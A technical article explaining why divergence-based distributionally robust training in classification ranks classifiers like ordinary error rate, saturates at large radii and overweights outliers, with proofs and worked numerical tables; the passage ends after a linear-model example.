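# Why Divergence-Based Robust Training Is Over-Pessimistic in Classification and Sensitive to Outliers

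## Robust training as a reweighting of the data

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for conditions that differ from those that produced its training data. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how bad a single prediction is. DRO instead fixes a set of probability distributions around the training distribution, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in that set. The method comes from operations research. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when he knows only the mean and variance of demand.

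A common version of robust training measures the distance between two distributions by an f-divergence, which compares their densities point by point. This version has two known failures in classification. When classifiers are scored by error rate, the worst case ranks them in the same order as the ordinary average, so robust training selects the same classifier as ordinary training. With the smooth losses used in practice, the worst case concentrates on mislabeled and outlying examples. Both failures occur because this version can shift weight so freely among the training examples.

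### What the average hides

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Let the training set hold N examples, and let ℓᵢ(θ) be the loss on example i of a model with parameters θ. ERM chooses the θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

ERM gives each example a weight of 1/N, so rare kinds of example count for little. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a model trained this way can be accurate overall but much less accurate on some groups. They set photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images had a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained by ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on test images overall, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. This second figure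 is the worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the predefined subgroup where the model does worst. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, overall accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%.

Such a model looks fine until the mix of examples changes. In subpopulation shift, for example, some subgroup of the training data becomes more common after deployment. If every training example has a group label, group DRO addresses this directly by minimizing the largest of the groups' average losses. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that group DRO needs these labels for both the training and validation data.

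Group labels are often unavailable. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered services such as speech recognition, whose operators may not ask users for demographic details and may not know in advance which groups need protection. DRO with an f-divergence appealed to the researchers because it needs no more supervision than ERM.

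### The adversary and its weights

Instead of counting every example equally, give example i a weight rᵢ. A weight of 3 makes the example three times as common as it was in the training data, and a weight of 0 removes it. DRO then solves

minimize over θ the maximum over r of (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

where the weights must satisfy three conditions: no rᵢ is negative, the rᵢ average 1, and (1/N) Σᵢ f(rᵢ) ≤ δ. The function f is convex with f(1) = 0, and the average of f(rᵢ) is the f-divergence of the reweighted data from the original data. The number δ, the radius, is the largest divergence that the conditions allow.

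Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe this as a game between a learner, who picks θ, and an adversary, who picks the weights. "Adversary" is only a name for the inner maximization. In practice the two moves alternate. Each iteration computes the losses of the current model, finds the weights that make their weighted average largest, and moves θ a small step to reduce the loss under those weights. By Danskin's theorem, this is a gradient step on the worst-case loss.

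Three choices of divergence matter for what follows.

| Version | Limit on the weights | Weights the adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler (KL), f(t) = t ln t | average of r ln r at most δ | proportional to exp(ℓᵢ/γ), with γ set so that the divergence equals δ |
| Chi-square, f(t) = (t − 1)² | average of (r − 1)² at most δ | a straight-line function of the loss, cut off at zero |
| CVaR at level α | no weight above 1/α | 1/α on the worst fraction α of the data, 0 on the rest |

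CVaR (conditional value at risk) equals the average loss over the worst fraction α of the examples, and the last row shows why. It fits the general scheme if f is 0 up to 1/α and infinite beyond, so that the cap replaces the radius. For chi-square, if δ is small enough to keep every weight above zero, the worst-case loss is L + √(δV), where L is the average loss and V is the variance of the losses. The second term is a multiple of the standard deviation, so if two models have the same average loss, the one with more uneven losses has the higher worst-case loss.

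Suppose eight of ten examples have loss 0.1 and two have loss 1.1, so the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.4. With chi-square and δ = 0.25, the adversary gives the two hard examples weight 2 and the eight easy ones weight 0.75, and the worst-case loss is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A KL radius of about 0.105 gives the same weights. CVaR at α = 0.5 puts weight 2 on the worst five examples, which are the two hard ones and any three of the others, and the worst-case loss is again 0.5. The versions agree here because the losses take only two values. They differ when a few losses are far above the rest, because KL weights grow exponentially with the loss, chi-square weights grow linearly, and CVaR weights cannot exceed 1/α.

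Papers define the chi-square divergence differently. Hu and colleagues and Hashimoto and colleagues use (t − 1)², as does everything below. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021), which is about making DRO less sensitive to outliers, uses half of that, so a radius ρ in its convention is δ = 2ρ here. *Drago* (2024), which is about faster algorithms for DRO, uses t² − 1. This needs no conversion because the weights r average 1, so r² − 1 and (r − 1)² have the same average. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the half, but their formula for computing the worst case contains the constant √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1), which belongs to the halved version. Under their own definition, the constant should be √((1/α − 1)² + 1). Their guarantee still holds because the larger constant only loosens the upper bound.

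Researchers use the radius δ for two different purposes. Some shrink δ in proportion to 1/N as the data grow, because they want to minimize the ordinary average loss and use the worst case to guard against sampling error. Hu and colleagues keep δ fixed because they want protection from a real change in the data between training and use, and more data from the training distribution does not make such a change less likely. Subpopulation shift is a change of this kind, so it calls for a fixed radius.

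### Why the adversary cannot invent examples

An f-divergence averages f applied to the ratio of new probability to old. Where the old probability is zero and the new one is not, the ratio is not finite, and the usual definition sets the divergence to infinity. The training data put zero probability on everything outside the N observed examples. So at any finite radius, the adversary cannot put weight on a new example, alter the pixels of an old one, or correct a label.

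*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (2019) treats the restriction to reweightings of the training data as a major shortcoming, and not only because it excludes groups missing from the data. If the distribution that produced the data is continuous, it lies outside the uncertainty set, so the worst case over the set does not directly guarantee anything about fresh data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) identifies the same limit. The usual alternative is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass has to move and lets it move anywhere, but the resulting problem is hard to solve for deep networks.

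The restriction to reweighting matters less for subpopulation shift than it may seem, because this shift only changes how common the existing kinds of example are. The adversary can make waterbirds on land twenty times as common. But if the training set has no waterbirds on land, no radius helps. And if someone labeled a landbird as a waterbird, the adversary can put weight on that mistake too.

### A guarantee for groups that nobody has labeled

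The case for using DRO without group labels rests on the fact that the CVaR at level α is at least the average loss of any group that makes up a share α or more of the data. If a group's share is p ≥ α, its average loss equals the weighted average loss over all the data when each member has weight 1/p and every other example has weight 0. These weights are non-negative, average 1, and never exceed 1/α, so the adversary can choose them. The CVaR is the largest weighted loss the adversary can reach, so it is at least the group's loss.

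If training brings the CVaR at α = 0.1 down to 0.4, then every group with at least a tenth of the data has an average loss of at most 0.4, even if nobody has identified that group. The groups may overlap. The user only has to guess the size of the smallest group worth protecting.

Zhai and colleagues show that the CVaR, which bounds the worst group loss from above, is itself at most the chi-square worst case with radius δ = (1/α − 1)². Hashimoto and colleagues use the same radius. When α is below one half, this radius lets the adversary reweight the data more than the guarantee requires. If no weight r exceeds 1/α and the weights average 1, then the average of r² is at most 1/α, so the chi-square divergence is at most 1/α − 1, and a radius of that size is enough. For a group that makes up one tenth of the data, δ can be 9 instead of 81.

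The tightness of the bound depends on how the losses are distributed among the groups. In the ten-example case, CVaR at α = 0.2 is 1.1. If the two hard examples form a group, that group's loss is exactly 1.1. If they belong to two different groups of two, each with one easy member, the worst group loss is only 0.6. Hashimoto and colleagues show more generally that the bound is tight when everyone in a group has the same loss. It is loosest when a group with low average loss has a small tail of very high losses, because DRO then puts extra weight on a group that did not need it.

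Their experiment suggests that the bound can still be useful. They trained simple next-word predictors on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in Standard American English, and had 1,000 online workers type tweets with the resulting autocomplete tool. From the workers' ratings, they simulated how the two user groups would grow or shrink over time. With DRO instead of ERM, median satisfaction in the minority group rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the tool rose from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight drop for the majority.

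The guarantee covers only losses on the data that the adversary reweights. A large network can fit every training example almost perfectly. All the losses are then near zero, so no choice of weights makes much difference. Sagawa and colleagues observed this even with group labels. On the celebrity photographs, under standard training settings, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group test accuracy of 41.1%.

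### The loss in training and the loss that counts

Unlike the autocomplete test, classification is evaluated by error rate, which brings in a second loss. Suppose the true label y is +1 or −1 and the classifier outputs a score whose sign is its prediction. The margin is y times the score, so it is negative when the prediction is wrong, and its size is the score's distance from the decision boundary. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate.

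Training on the zero-one loss is impractical because it is flat except for a jump at margin zero. A small change in θ usually leaves the loss unchanged, which gives gradient methods no direction in which to improve. Practitioners therefore train on a smooth surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)) or, with more than two classes, the cross-entropy loss, but still evaluate the classifier by the zero-one loss. In regression, the squared error can serve for both training and evaluation.

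The choice of loss changes how much the adversary gains by putting weight on an example. Predictions with margins −0.1 and −10 both have zero-one loss 1, so the adversary gains the same from weight on either. Their logistic losses are 0.74 and 10.0, so with that loss it gains about thirteen times as much from weight on the second.

### Two meanings of "over-pessimistic"

Critics of DRO use "pessimistic", or close variants of it, in two senses. In one of them, Hu and colleagues use "too pessimistic" to describe their finding that DRO with f-divergences, applied to classification, ends up with the classifier that fits the training distribution, as ERM would, even though DRO is meant for shifted data. They attribute this to the losses used in classification and to an uncertainty set that gives the adversary too much freedom.

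Sagawa and colleagues mean something else when they warn that a divergence ball can produce overly pessimistic models. They mean that the model is trained for the worst distribution in the ball, which is implausible. In that case DRO does depart from ERM, but in a way that hurts the model. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) explains that an uncertainty set that is too small misses the shifts one cares about, while one that is too large includes distributions on which no model can do well.

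Researchers adopted divergence balls in response to implausible worst cases. Kuhn and colleagues recount that earlier DRO allowed every distribution with a given mean and variance, however odd its shape, and that the ball was attractive because its radius could shrink. Protecting unlabeled groups requires a larger radius again. The smallest radius that covers every possible group of one tenth of the data is δ = 9. At that radius, the adversary can put all its weight on any tenth of the examples, including a tenth that have nothing in common except that the model misclassifies them.

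## Why the worst case of the zero-one loss ranks classifiers by average error

The adversary raises the loss by moving weight onto misclassified examples. The zero-one loss counts every mistake the same, so it makes no difference which of these examples get the weight. A classifier's worst-case error therefore depends only on the share of the data it gets wrong. Hu and colleagues proved this in 2018 for f-divergences in general.

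### The theorem

Let E(θ) be the error rate of the classifier with parameters θ. Let W(θ) be its worst-case error, the largest weighted error that the adversary can reach at radius δ. The theorem covers every f-divergence and every positive δ. For any two parameter settings θ₁ and θ₂:

- If W(θ₁) < 1, then W(θ₁) < W(θ₂) exactly when E(θ₁) < E(θ₂).
- If W(θ₁) = 1 and E(θ₁) ≤ E(θ₂), then W(θ₂) = 1.

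This holds for any type of model, on both the true distribution and a finite dataset. So if at least one available classifier has a worst-case error below 1, the classifiers with the lowest worst-case error are exactly the ones with the lowest error rate.

### The proof

Suppose a classifier is wrong on a share p of the N examples in a dataset, with p strictly between 0 and 1. Its weighted error is the sum of the weights on those wrong examples, divided by N.

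The adversary can achieve the same weighted error with just two weights, one for wrong examples and one for right ones. For any permitted weights, let r₁ be the average weight of the wrong examples and r₀ the average weight of the right ones. If every wrong example gets weight r₁ and every right example gets weight r₀, the weights still average 1 and the weighted error is still p·r₁. The divergence cannot go up, because f is convex, and a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function (Jensen's inequality). So the new weights are permitted too. Suppose two of ten examples are wrong, with weights 3 and 1, and the right ones have weight 0.75 each. The weighted error is 0.4 and the chi-square divergence is 0.45. Changing the weights of both wrong examples to 2 leaves the weighted error at 0.4 and lowers the divergence to 0.25.

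Now write q for the weighted error p·r₁. Because the weights average 1, q fixes both of them: r₁ = q/p and r₀ = (1 − q)/(1 − p). The adversary's whole problem is to find the largest q between p and 1 with

p·f(q/p) + (1 − p)·f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ δ

The worst-case error depends on the classifier only through its average error rate p, so two classifiers with the same p have the same worst-case error even if they fail on entirely different examples.

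It remains to show that the worst case rises with p. Hu and colleagues do this by interpolating between weights and splitting the problem into cases, but there is a shorter proof. Suppose the worst-case error at p is below 1, so that r₀ is above zero, and a second classifier has a higher error rate p′. Only the number of errors matters, so we may assume that the second classifier makes all the mistakes of the first and some additional ones. The adversary can keep the same weights, because the conditions on them do not involve the classifier. Each additional mistake has weight r₀, so the weighted error rises by r₀(p′ − p). The second classifier's worst-case error is at least this large, so it is strictly higher than the first's. If the worst-case error at p is already 1, the same weights also give an error of 1 for the second classifier, which proves the other half of the theorem.

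### Two closed forms

For chi-square, the divergence of the two-weight solution simplifies to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to δ gives

worst-case error = p + √(δp(1 − p)) for p up to 1/(1 + δ), and 1 beyond that

With δ = 0.5, a classifier with a 10% error rate has a worst-case error of 0.1 + √(0.5 × 0.09), or about 31%, and one with a 20% error rate has a worst-case error of about 48%. At the 10% error rate, the adversary gives each misclassified example a weight of about 3.1 and each correctly classified one about 0.76.

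The worst-case zero-one loss follows the earlier formula, average loss plus √(δ × variance). Each loss is 0 or 1, so the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average loss. Two classifiers with the same average loss therefore have the same variance, and the variance term cannot separate them.

For CVaR at level α, the worst-case error is min(1, p/α), where p is the share of examples the classifier gets wrong. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof. No example's weight can exceed 1/α, so the weighted error is at most p/α. It also cannot exceed 1. If p is at most α, the adversary reaches p/α by giving every wrong example the full weight of 1/α and spreading the remaining weight over the right ones. If p is larger than α, the wrong examples can take all the weight, and the error is 1.

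Proposition 1 of Zhai and colleagues follows. Any classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest CVaR, and if the lowest error is below α, the two sets of minimizers are the same. In the proof, they write that once the lowest error is below α, the CVaR equals p/α for every classifier in the class, but this is true only for classifiers with error at most α. The proposition still holds, since a classifier with a larger error has a CVaR of 1 and cannot be a minimizer.

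The KL version has no formula this simple, but the equation for q is easy to solve numerically. The table gives worst-case errors for all three.

| Error rate | Chi-square, δ = 0.5 | KL, δ = 0.5 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 8.0% | 22% | 2% |
| 10% | 31% | 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 48% | 66% | 40% |
| 40% | 75% | 88% | 80% |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The versions disagree widely about how bad the worst case is, and they agree completely on the order.

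Operations researchers knew a version of this result before 2018 from their work on chance constraints, which allow a bad event, such as a power line overloading, as long as its probability stays below a set level. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, trace it to work from 2013 and 2016, which showed that an event's worst-case probability over a divergence ball depends only on its probability under the original distribution. A robust chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution in the ball, is therefore equivalent to an ordinary one with a stricter level. To keep an event's probability below 5% for every distribution in a chi-square ball with δ = 0.5, it is enough to keep it below about 0.42% under the original distribution. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk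 levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, use such adjusted levels in methods that solve these problems by sampling. The theorem about classifiers is this result applied to the event that a classifier makes a mistake.

### Choosing a model by its worst-case error

Suppose we train several versions of a model with different settings, such as the strength of regularization (a penalty on large parameters). Hu and colleagues point out that choosing the version with the lowest worst-case error on held-out data just picks the one with the lowest ordinary error. This is true for any divergence and radius, as long as the worst case stays below 1.

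Worst-case error also ranks training methods in the same order as ordinary error, so Hu and colleagues left it out of their main results and reported ordinary error and a group-level measure. On satimage, a dataset of satellite images, linear classifiers trained by ERM had a test error of 25.2%, and those trained by DRO with KL and δ = 0.5 had 30.8%. At that radius, these correspond to worst-case errors of about 73% and 79%, so DRO did worse even on the measure it is meant to improve.

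The training used a different loss, so this is not a paradox. If a researcher could minimize the worst-case zero-one loss directly, the result would match ERM on the zero-one loss.

### Saturation

Once the worst-case error reaches 1, it stays at 1 for every higher average error, so it cannot distinguish between classifiers beyond that point. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate. At α = 0.1, its worst-case error is 1 because the adversary can put all the weight on the tenth of the data that the classifier gets wrong. A classifier that is wrong on every example also has a worst-case error of 1.

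The worst case saturates at an error rate of 1/(1 + δ) for chi-square, e^(−δ) for KL, and α for CVaR. At δ = 0.5, this rate is 67% for chi-square and 61% for KL, which few usable classifiers would reach. The radii needed to protect small groups are much larger. At δ = 9, the chi-square radius that covers every group of one tenth of the data, the worst case saturates at an error rate of 10%. At δ = 81, the radius that the usual bound prescribes for the same groups, it saturates at about 1.2%.

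Many ordinary tasks are harder than that. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, linear classifiers trained by ERM had test errors above 10% on six of eight datasets. At δ = 9, all six of those classifiers would have a worst-case error of 1, as would any classifier with a higher test error. The same problem arises with the bird photographs, where waterbirds on land were about 1.2% of the training images, so protecting them with CVaR takes an α of about 0.012. On data with that mix, a classifier with the ERM network's overall test error of 2.7% has a CVaR of 1.

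In the saturated range, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error still has the lowest worst-case error, but it ties with the rest. Aigner-Horev and colleagues state that every ERM solution also minimizes the worst-case error on the training data, and that other minimizers exist only if the minimum is 1. Selecting models by worst-case error at a large radius is therefore risky. If the best available error is 12% and α is 0.1, a search over settings may return a classifier with 60% error, because every candidate has a worst-case error of 1. The fix is to break ties by ordinary error, or to use ordinary error from the start.

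### The same order, but a harder estimate

Although the two measures rank classifiers alike, estimating the worst-case error accurately can take much more data than estimating the average error, a difference Aigner-Horev and colleagues studied. In the chi-square formula, the slope of the worst-case error grows like 1/√p as the error rate p approaches zero, so a tiny mistake in estimating a small p becomes a large mistake in the worst-case error. For example, a classifier with no errors on its training data has a worst-case training error of zero at any radius, but if its true error rate is 1%, its true worst-case error at δ = 0.5 is 8%.

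Because of the same amplification, a low worst-case error requires a much lower ordinary error. At δ = 0.5, a worst-case error of 10% requires an ordinary error of about 1.5%, and a worst-case error of 1% requires about 0.02%, so this tenfold reduction in worst-case error requires a 77-fold reduction in ordinary error.

Aigner-Horev and colleagues show that when some classifier in the class makes no errors, the number of examples needed to reduce the worst-case error to ε grows like 1/ε² for chi-square at a fixed radius, compared with 1/ε for the ordinary error. No learning method can improve on this rate, and ERM matches it up to a logarithmic factor. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the number grows like 1/ε² for both errors, and a larger radius only raises the constant. Earlier work had left a gap, with an upper bound of 1/ε⁴.

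The results of Aigner-Horev and colleagues cover a family of f-divergences that includes chi-square but not KL. As the ordinary error p approaches zero, the worst-case error at KL radius δ is about δ/ln(1/p), which falls extremely slowly. For a worst-case error of 1% at δ = 0.5, the ordinary error would have to be below 10⁻²⁴, which no dataset could confirm. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the number of examples needed under KL as an open problem and suggest that it may grow faster than any power of 1/ε.

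### Is robust training pointless, or is ERM already robust?

Hu and colleagues see the theorem as a failure of DRO and call the result too pessimistic. Zhai and colleagues draw the same conclusion for CVaR, writing that there is "no hope to obtain a better model than ERM" with any learning algorithm.

On a more favorable reading, the same mathematics shows that anyone who wants the lowest error under the worst reweighting in the ball can choose the classifier with the lowest ordinary error, with no special training. Aigner-Horev and colleagues strengthen this reading by showing that ERM does well on the true distribution and not only on the training set. The ordinary error also bounds the error under reweighting, so a classifier with an error rate of 1% is wrong on at most 8% of any population within chi-square distance 0.5 of the original.

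Both readings accept the theorem but differ on whether the ball describes a change anyone expects. It occasionally might. For example, spammers who notice which messages get past a filter will send more of them, so incoming mail shifts toward the filter's mistakes. A filter that makes fewer mistakes to begin with is a sensible defense against this. By contrast, a change in the mix of customers or patients makes whole groups more common, including the members the classifier gets right. The adversary in the theorem can increase the weight of only the misclassified examples, because nothing ties the weights of different examples together.

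The guarantee for groups is also weaker than it may appear. With CVaR, a classifier with average error p has an error rate of at most p/α on any group making up a share α of the data. A classifier with 2% error overall is wrong on at most 20% of any tenth of the data, because even if all its mistakes fall in that tenth, they make up a fifth of it. This holds for every classifier, however it was trained. For someone who turned to DRO because an accurate model fails on a rare group, the only way to improve this guarantee is to reduce the average error further.

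### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem does not apply to error rates on predefined groups. For instance, a dataset might have 1,000 examples, 100 of them in one group. Classifier A makes 100 mistakes, 10 of them in the group, so its error rate is 10% both inside and outside the group. Classifier B also makes 100 mistakes, one on every member of the group. The worst-group error is 10% for A and 100% for B, but the worst-case error at chi-square radius 0.5 is 31% for both. A third classifier with 120 evenly spread mistakes has a worst-case error of 35%, so this measure ranks it below B. The theorem gives no reason to prefer A to B or to consider them equally good. If the weights must be equal within each group, the averaging step in the proof fails, because the adversary cannot weight a group's correctly and incorrectly classified examples differently.

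The proof also requires every loss to be exactly 0 or 1. A classifier that chooses its prediction at random can have an expected loss between 0 and 1, and the worst case then need not rank classifiers by average error.

The result also doesn't carry over to uncertainty sets that let examples move. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) studies the worst-case error over a Wasserstein ball, where the adversary can shift inputs but not change labels. This error depends on how far each input is from the nearest one that the classifier gets wrong. For example, suppose two classifiers make no training errors, but this distance is 0.1 for every input with the first classifier and 1 with the second. If the average distance moved may be at most 0.05, the adversary can make the first classifier get half of the data wrong and the second only a twentieth. With an f-divergence,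 both have a worst-case error of zero.

The theorem applies to the zero-one loss used to score a classifier. Training uses a surrogate loss, which is higher for some mistakes than for others. Averaging the weights over all the wrong examples would then lower the weighted loss that the adversary maximizes, because it would take weight away from the mistakes with the highest loss.

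## What changes when training uses a smooth surrogate loss

With a surrogate loss, two classifiers that make the same number of mistakes can have different worst-case losses, so the adversary's weights can change which classifier training selects. Whether they do depends largely on how flexible the model is. Hu and colleagues proved that if the model can output any score for any input, robust training still gives the same predictions as the best classifier for the training distribution. A linear model has to fit some inputs worse to fit others better, so robust training can select a different classifier, and often a worse one. A network that fits every training example tends to learn the same classifier it would under ERM.

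### Classification-calibrated losses

Suppose an input has the label +1 in 70% of cases. The expected logistic loss of a score s is then 0.7 ln(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.3 ln(1 + e^s), which is lowest at s = ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. This score is positive, so it predicts the more likely label, +1.

A loss is classification-calibrated if, at every input where one label is more likely than the other, the score with the lowest average loss always predicts the more likely label. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe showed that a convex function of the margin is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at margin zero and has a negative slope there. The logistic loss, the exponential loss e^(−margin) and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) all meet this condition. The loss max(0, −margin) does not, because it has a kink at zero. Its average is lowest at a score of zero whatever the label probabilities are, and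 a score of zero predicts neither label.

For a given data distribution, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts the more likely label at every input, and no classifier has a lower error rate. With unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, ERM with a calibrated loss finds this classifier.

### Theorem 2: the same predictions as ERM

Theorem 2 of Hu and colleagues extends this to DRO. It assumes that the data are unlimited, the model can be any measurable function, f is differentiable, and the loss is calibrated and treats the classes alike, as margin-based losses and cross-entropy do. The robust solution then predicts the same label as the Bayes-optimal classifier of the training distribution at every input to which the adversary gives positive weight. Elsewhere the prediction does not affect the weighted loss, so the theorem guarantees only that at least one robust solution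 is Bayes-optimal at every input. With KL, every weight is positive, so every robust solution is Bayes-optimal.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose people label an image "dog" 70% of the time and "cat" 30% of the time, and the robust classifier predicts "cat".

1. The robust classifier minimizes the average loss under the adversary's final weights. The loss is calibrated, so "cat" must be the more common label after reweighting. Each cat example must therefore have more than 7/3 times the weight of each dog example.
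2. The classifier predicts "cat", so the dog examples have the higher loss. Otherwise, swapping the scores of the two classes would lower the weighted loss.
3. The adversary could therefore move a little weight from the cat examples to the dog examples. This would raise the weighted loss. It would also bring the two weights closer together, and since f is convex, the divergence would not go up.

So the weights were not the worst case, which is a contradiction. Step 1 holds for losses that are convex in the score, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues state it for all calibrated losses, but without convexity a minimax solution might not minimize the loss under its own worst-case weights.

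The argument in step 3 works because the adversary can weight the cat and dog examples separately even though their images are the same. The proof of the zero-one result in Theorem 1 also depends on the adversary being able to do this.

### Theorem 3: robust training as ERM with a steeper loss

Theorem 2 covers an ideal model with unlimited data. Theorem 3 covers real models trained on finite data, provided the output is a single score, as in binary classification. It shows that any stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the robust objective is also a stationary point of ERM with a different, steeper loss.

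A loss is steeper than another loss ℓ if its slope equals the slope of ℓ times h(ℓ), where the function h is never negative, never decreases and is not constant. The steeper loss therefore puts relatively more emphasis on examples where ℓ is high.

At a stationary point of the robust objective, the weighted sum of the examples' gradients is zero. The adversary never gives a lower weight to an example with a higher loss, since swapping the two weights would raise the total weighted loss. It can also give equal weights to examples with equal losses, by the averaging argument from the zero-one proof. The weight is therefore a non-decreasing function h of the loss ℓ. The sum of the gradients weighted by h(ℓ) is exactly the gradient of ERM with the steeper loss, so that gradient is also zero.

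For a linear model with a convex loss, both problems are convex, so the two objectives share a global minimum. But the steeper loss isn't known in advance, because h depends on the weights at the solution and changes with the data and the radius.

For KL the steeper loss has a simple form. The weights are proportional to exp(ℓ/γ), where γ is the temperature, which the adversary lowers as the radius grows. Multiplying the slope of ℓ by exp(ℓ/γ) gives the slope of γ·exp(ℓ/γ). For the logistic loss ℓ = ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the steeper loss is therefore, up to a constant factor,

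(1 + e^(−margin))^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 this is 1 + e^(−margin), the exponential loss plus a constant. The table shows how strongly an example influences the model, measured by the size of the slope before dividing by the average weight.

| Temperature | Slope at margin 0 | Slope at margin −4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (γ infinite) | 0.5 | 0.98 | 2 |
| γ = 2 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 10 |
| γ = 1 | 1 | 54.6 | 55 |
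| γ = 0.5 | 2 | 3,036 | 1,518 |

Under ERM, the slope of the loss for any example is at most 1, however wrong the prediction, while under KL it has no limit. The difference is almost entirely in misclassified examples. At margin +4, the slope is 0.018 for both the logistic and the exponential loss.

Chi-square has a milder steepening effect because its weights are linear in the loss. In the earlier ten-example case with δ = 0.25, the weight is 0.625 + 1.25ℓ, so the steeper loss is 0.625ℓ + 0.625ℓ².

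Hu and colleagues also show, in Lemma 1, that the steeper loss is still calibrated if the original loss is a convex calibrated function of the margin and h is positive at the loss value for a score of zero. The condition on h means that the adversary must give some weight to an example exactly on the decision boundary. KL always meets this condition. From this they conclude that robust training, like ERM, aims for the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution.

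### What happens to the scores

The KL formula shows Theorem 2 at work. Suppose the label +1 has probability η at some input. The score that minimizes the average steeper loss is

s = ln(η/(1 − η)) / (1 + 1/γ)

ERM with the logistic loss gives the score ln(η/(1 − η)). Robust training divides every such score by the same number, which keeps its sign but makes the model less confident. At γ = 1, the robust model gives a probability of 60% to a label that is right 70% of the time, and 91% to one that is right 99% of the time.

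The shrinkage can be large. Suppose the less likely label has a 10% probability at every input, and the KL radius is 0.5, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues. Then γ is about 0.009, and the model gives a probability of 50.5% to a label that is right 90% of the time. Its predicted labels are still Bayes-optimal, but none of its predictions would pass an 80% confidence threshold.

### When the adversary can balance the labels

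Theorem 2 needs a condition that is missing from its proof. Step 1 requires one label to be strictly more common after reweighting, but a strong enough adversary can make the two labels equally common at every input. In the 10% example, it does this by giving weight 5 to examples with the less likely label and weight 0.56 to the others.

Under these weights, every classifier has an average logistic loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, and only a classifier that outputs a score of zero for every input attains this minimum. That classifier's loss is ln 2 under any weights, so it is the only robust solution, although it does not favor either class for any input.

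The adversary can choose these weights when the chi-square radius is at least 1.78, the KL radius is at least 0.51, or CVaR's α is at most 0.2. At these same thresholds, the best classifier's worst-case error reaches 50%. Protecting every group that makes up one tenth of the data requires a stronger adversary than any of these thresholds gives.

A flexible model trained on a finite dataset may never show this collapse, because each input usually appears only once, with one label, and the model can fit it. The collapse matters for models too simple to memorize the noise.

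### CVaR and the flat loss

Theorem 2 does not cover CVaR, whose f jumps from zero to infinity at 1/α and so is not differentiable. The steeper loss for CVaR is (1/α)·max(ℓ − t, 0), where t is the cutoff loss for the worst fraction α of examples. Examples with a loss below t do not affect training.

The logistic loss is ln 2 on the decision boundary and higher than that exactly when the model misclassifies the example, so t exceeds ln 2 whenever the model misclassifies more than a fraction α of the training data. The adversary then gives no weight to examples at the boundary, where the clipped loss is flat, and Lemma 1's condition fails. With t = 1.5, for example, the clipped loss is zero for all margins above −1.25. Any score between −1.25 and 1.25 therefore has zero clipped loss under either label, so the clipped loss does not distinguish right predictions from wrong ones in that range.

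This is a problem during training, and possibly at a poor stationary point of a neural network, but not at the best solution. A model that outputs zero everywhere has a CVaR of ln 2, so the best CVaR is at most ln 2, and at the best solution t cannot exceed it. If the best CVaR is below ln 2, the clipped loss slopes downward at the boundary and is calibrated, so the conclusion of Theorem 2 also holds for CVaR. If the best CVaR equals ln 2, the model that outputs zero everywhere is one of the solutions.

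Chi-square weights can also reach zero at large radii, so the same caution applies to them. Whether the condition in Lemma 1 holds depends on the divergence, the model, the loss and the data, though Hu and colleagues call it mild in practice.

### A model that has to compromise

Calibration guarantees the right prediction only if the model's score can be set separately at each input. This is impossible for a linear model, so different calibrated losses can lead to different classifiers.

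A small training set has thirteen examples with a single feature x. Six are at x = 1 with label +1, six are at x = −1 with label −1, and one is at x = −5 with label +1. The score is ax + b. The ERM objective with the logistic loss is minimized at a = 0.52 and b = 0.32. The KL DRO objective at γ = 1, which here corresponds to a radius of only 0.015, is minimized at a = 0.18 and b = 0.20.

| | ERM | KL DRO, δ = 0.015 |
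|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | x = −0.63 | x = −1.11 |
| Mistakes | 1 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Average logistic loss | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Worst-case logistic loss | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Worst-case error | 13% | 62% |

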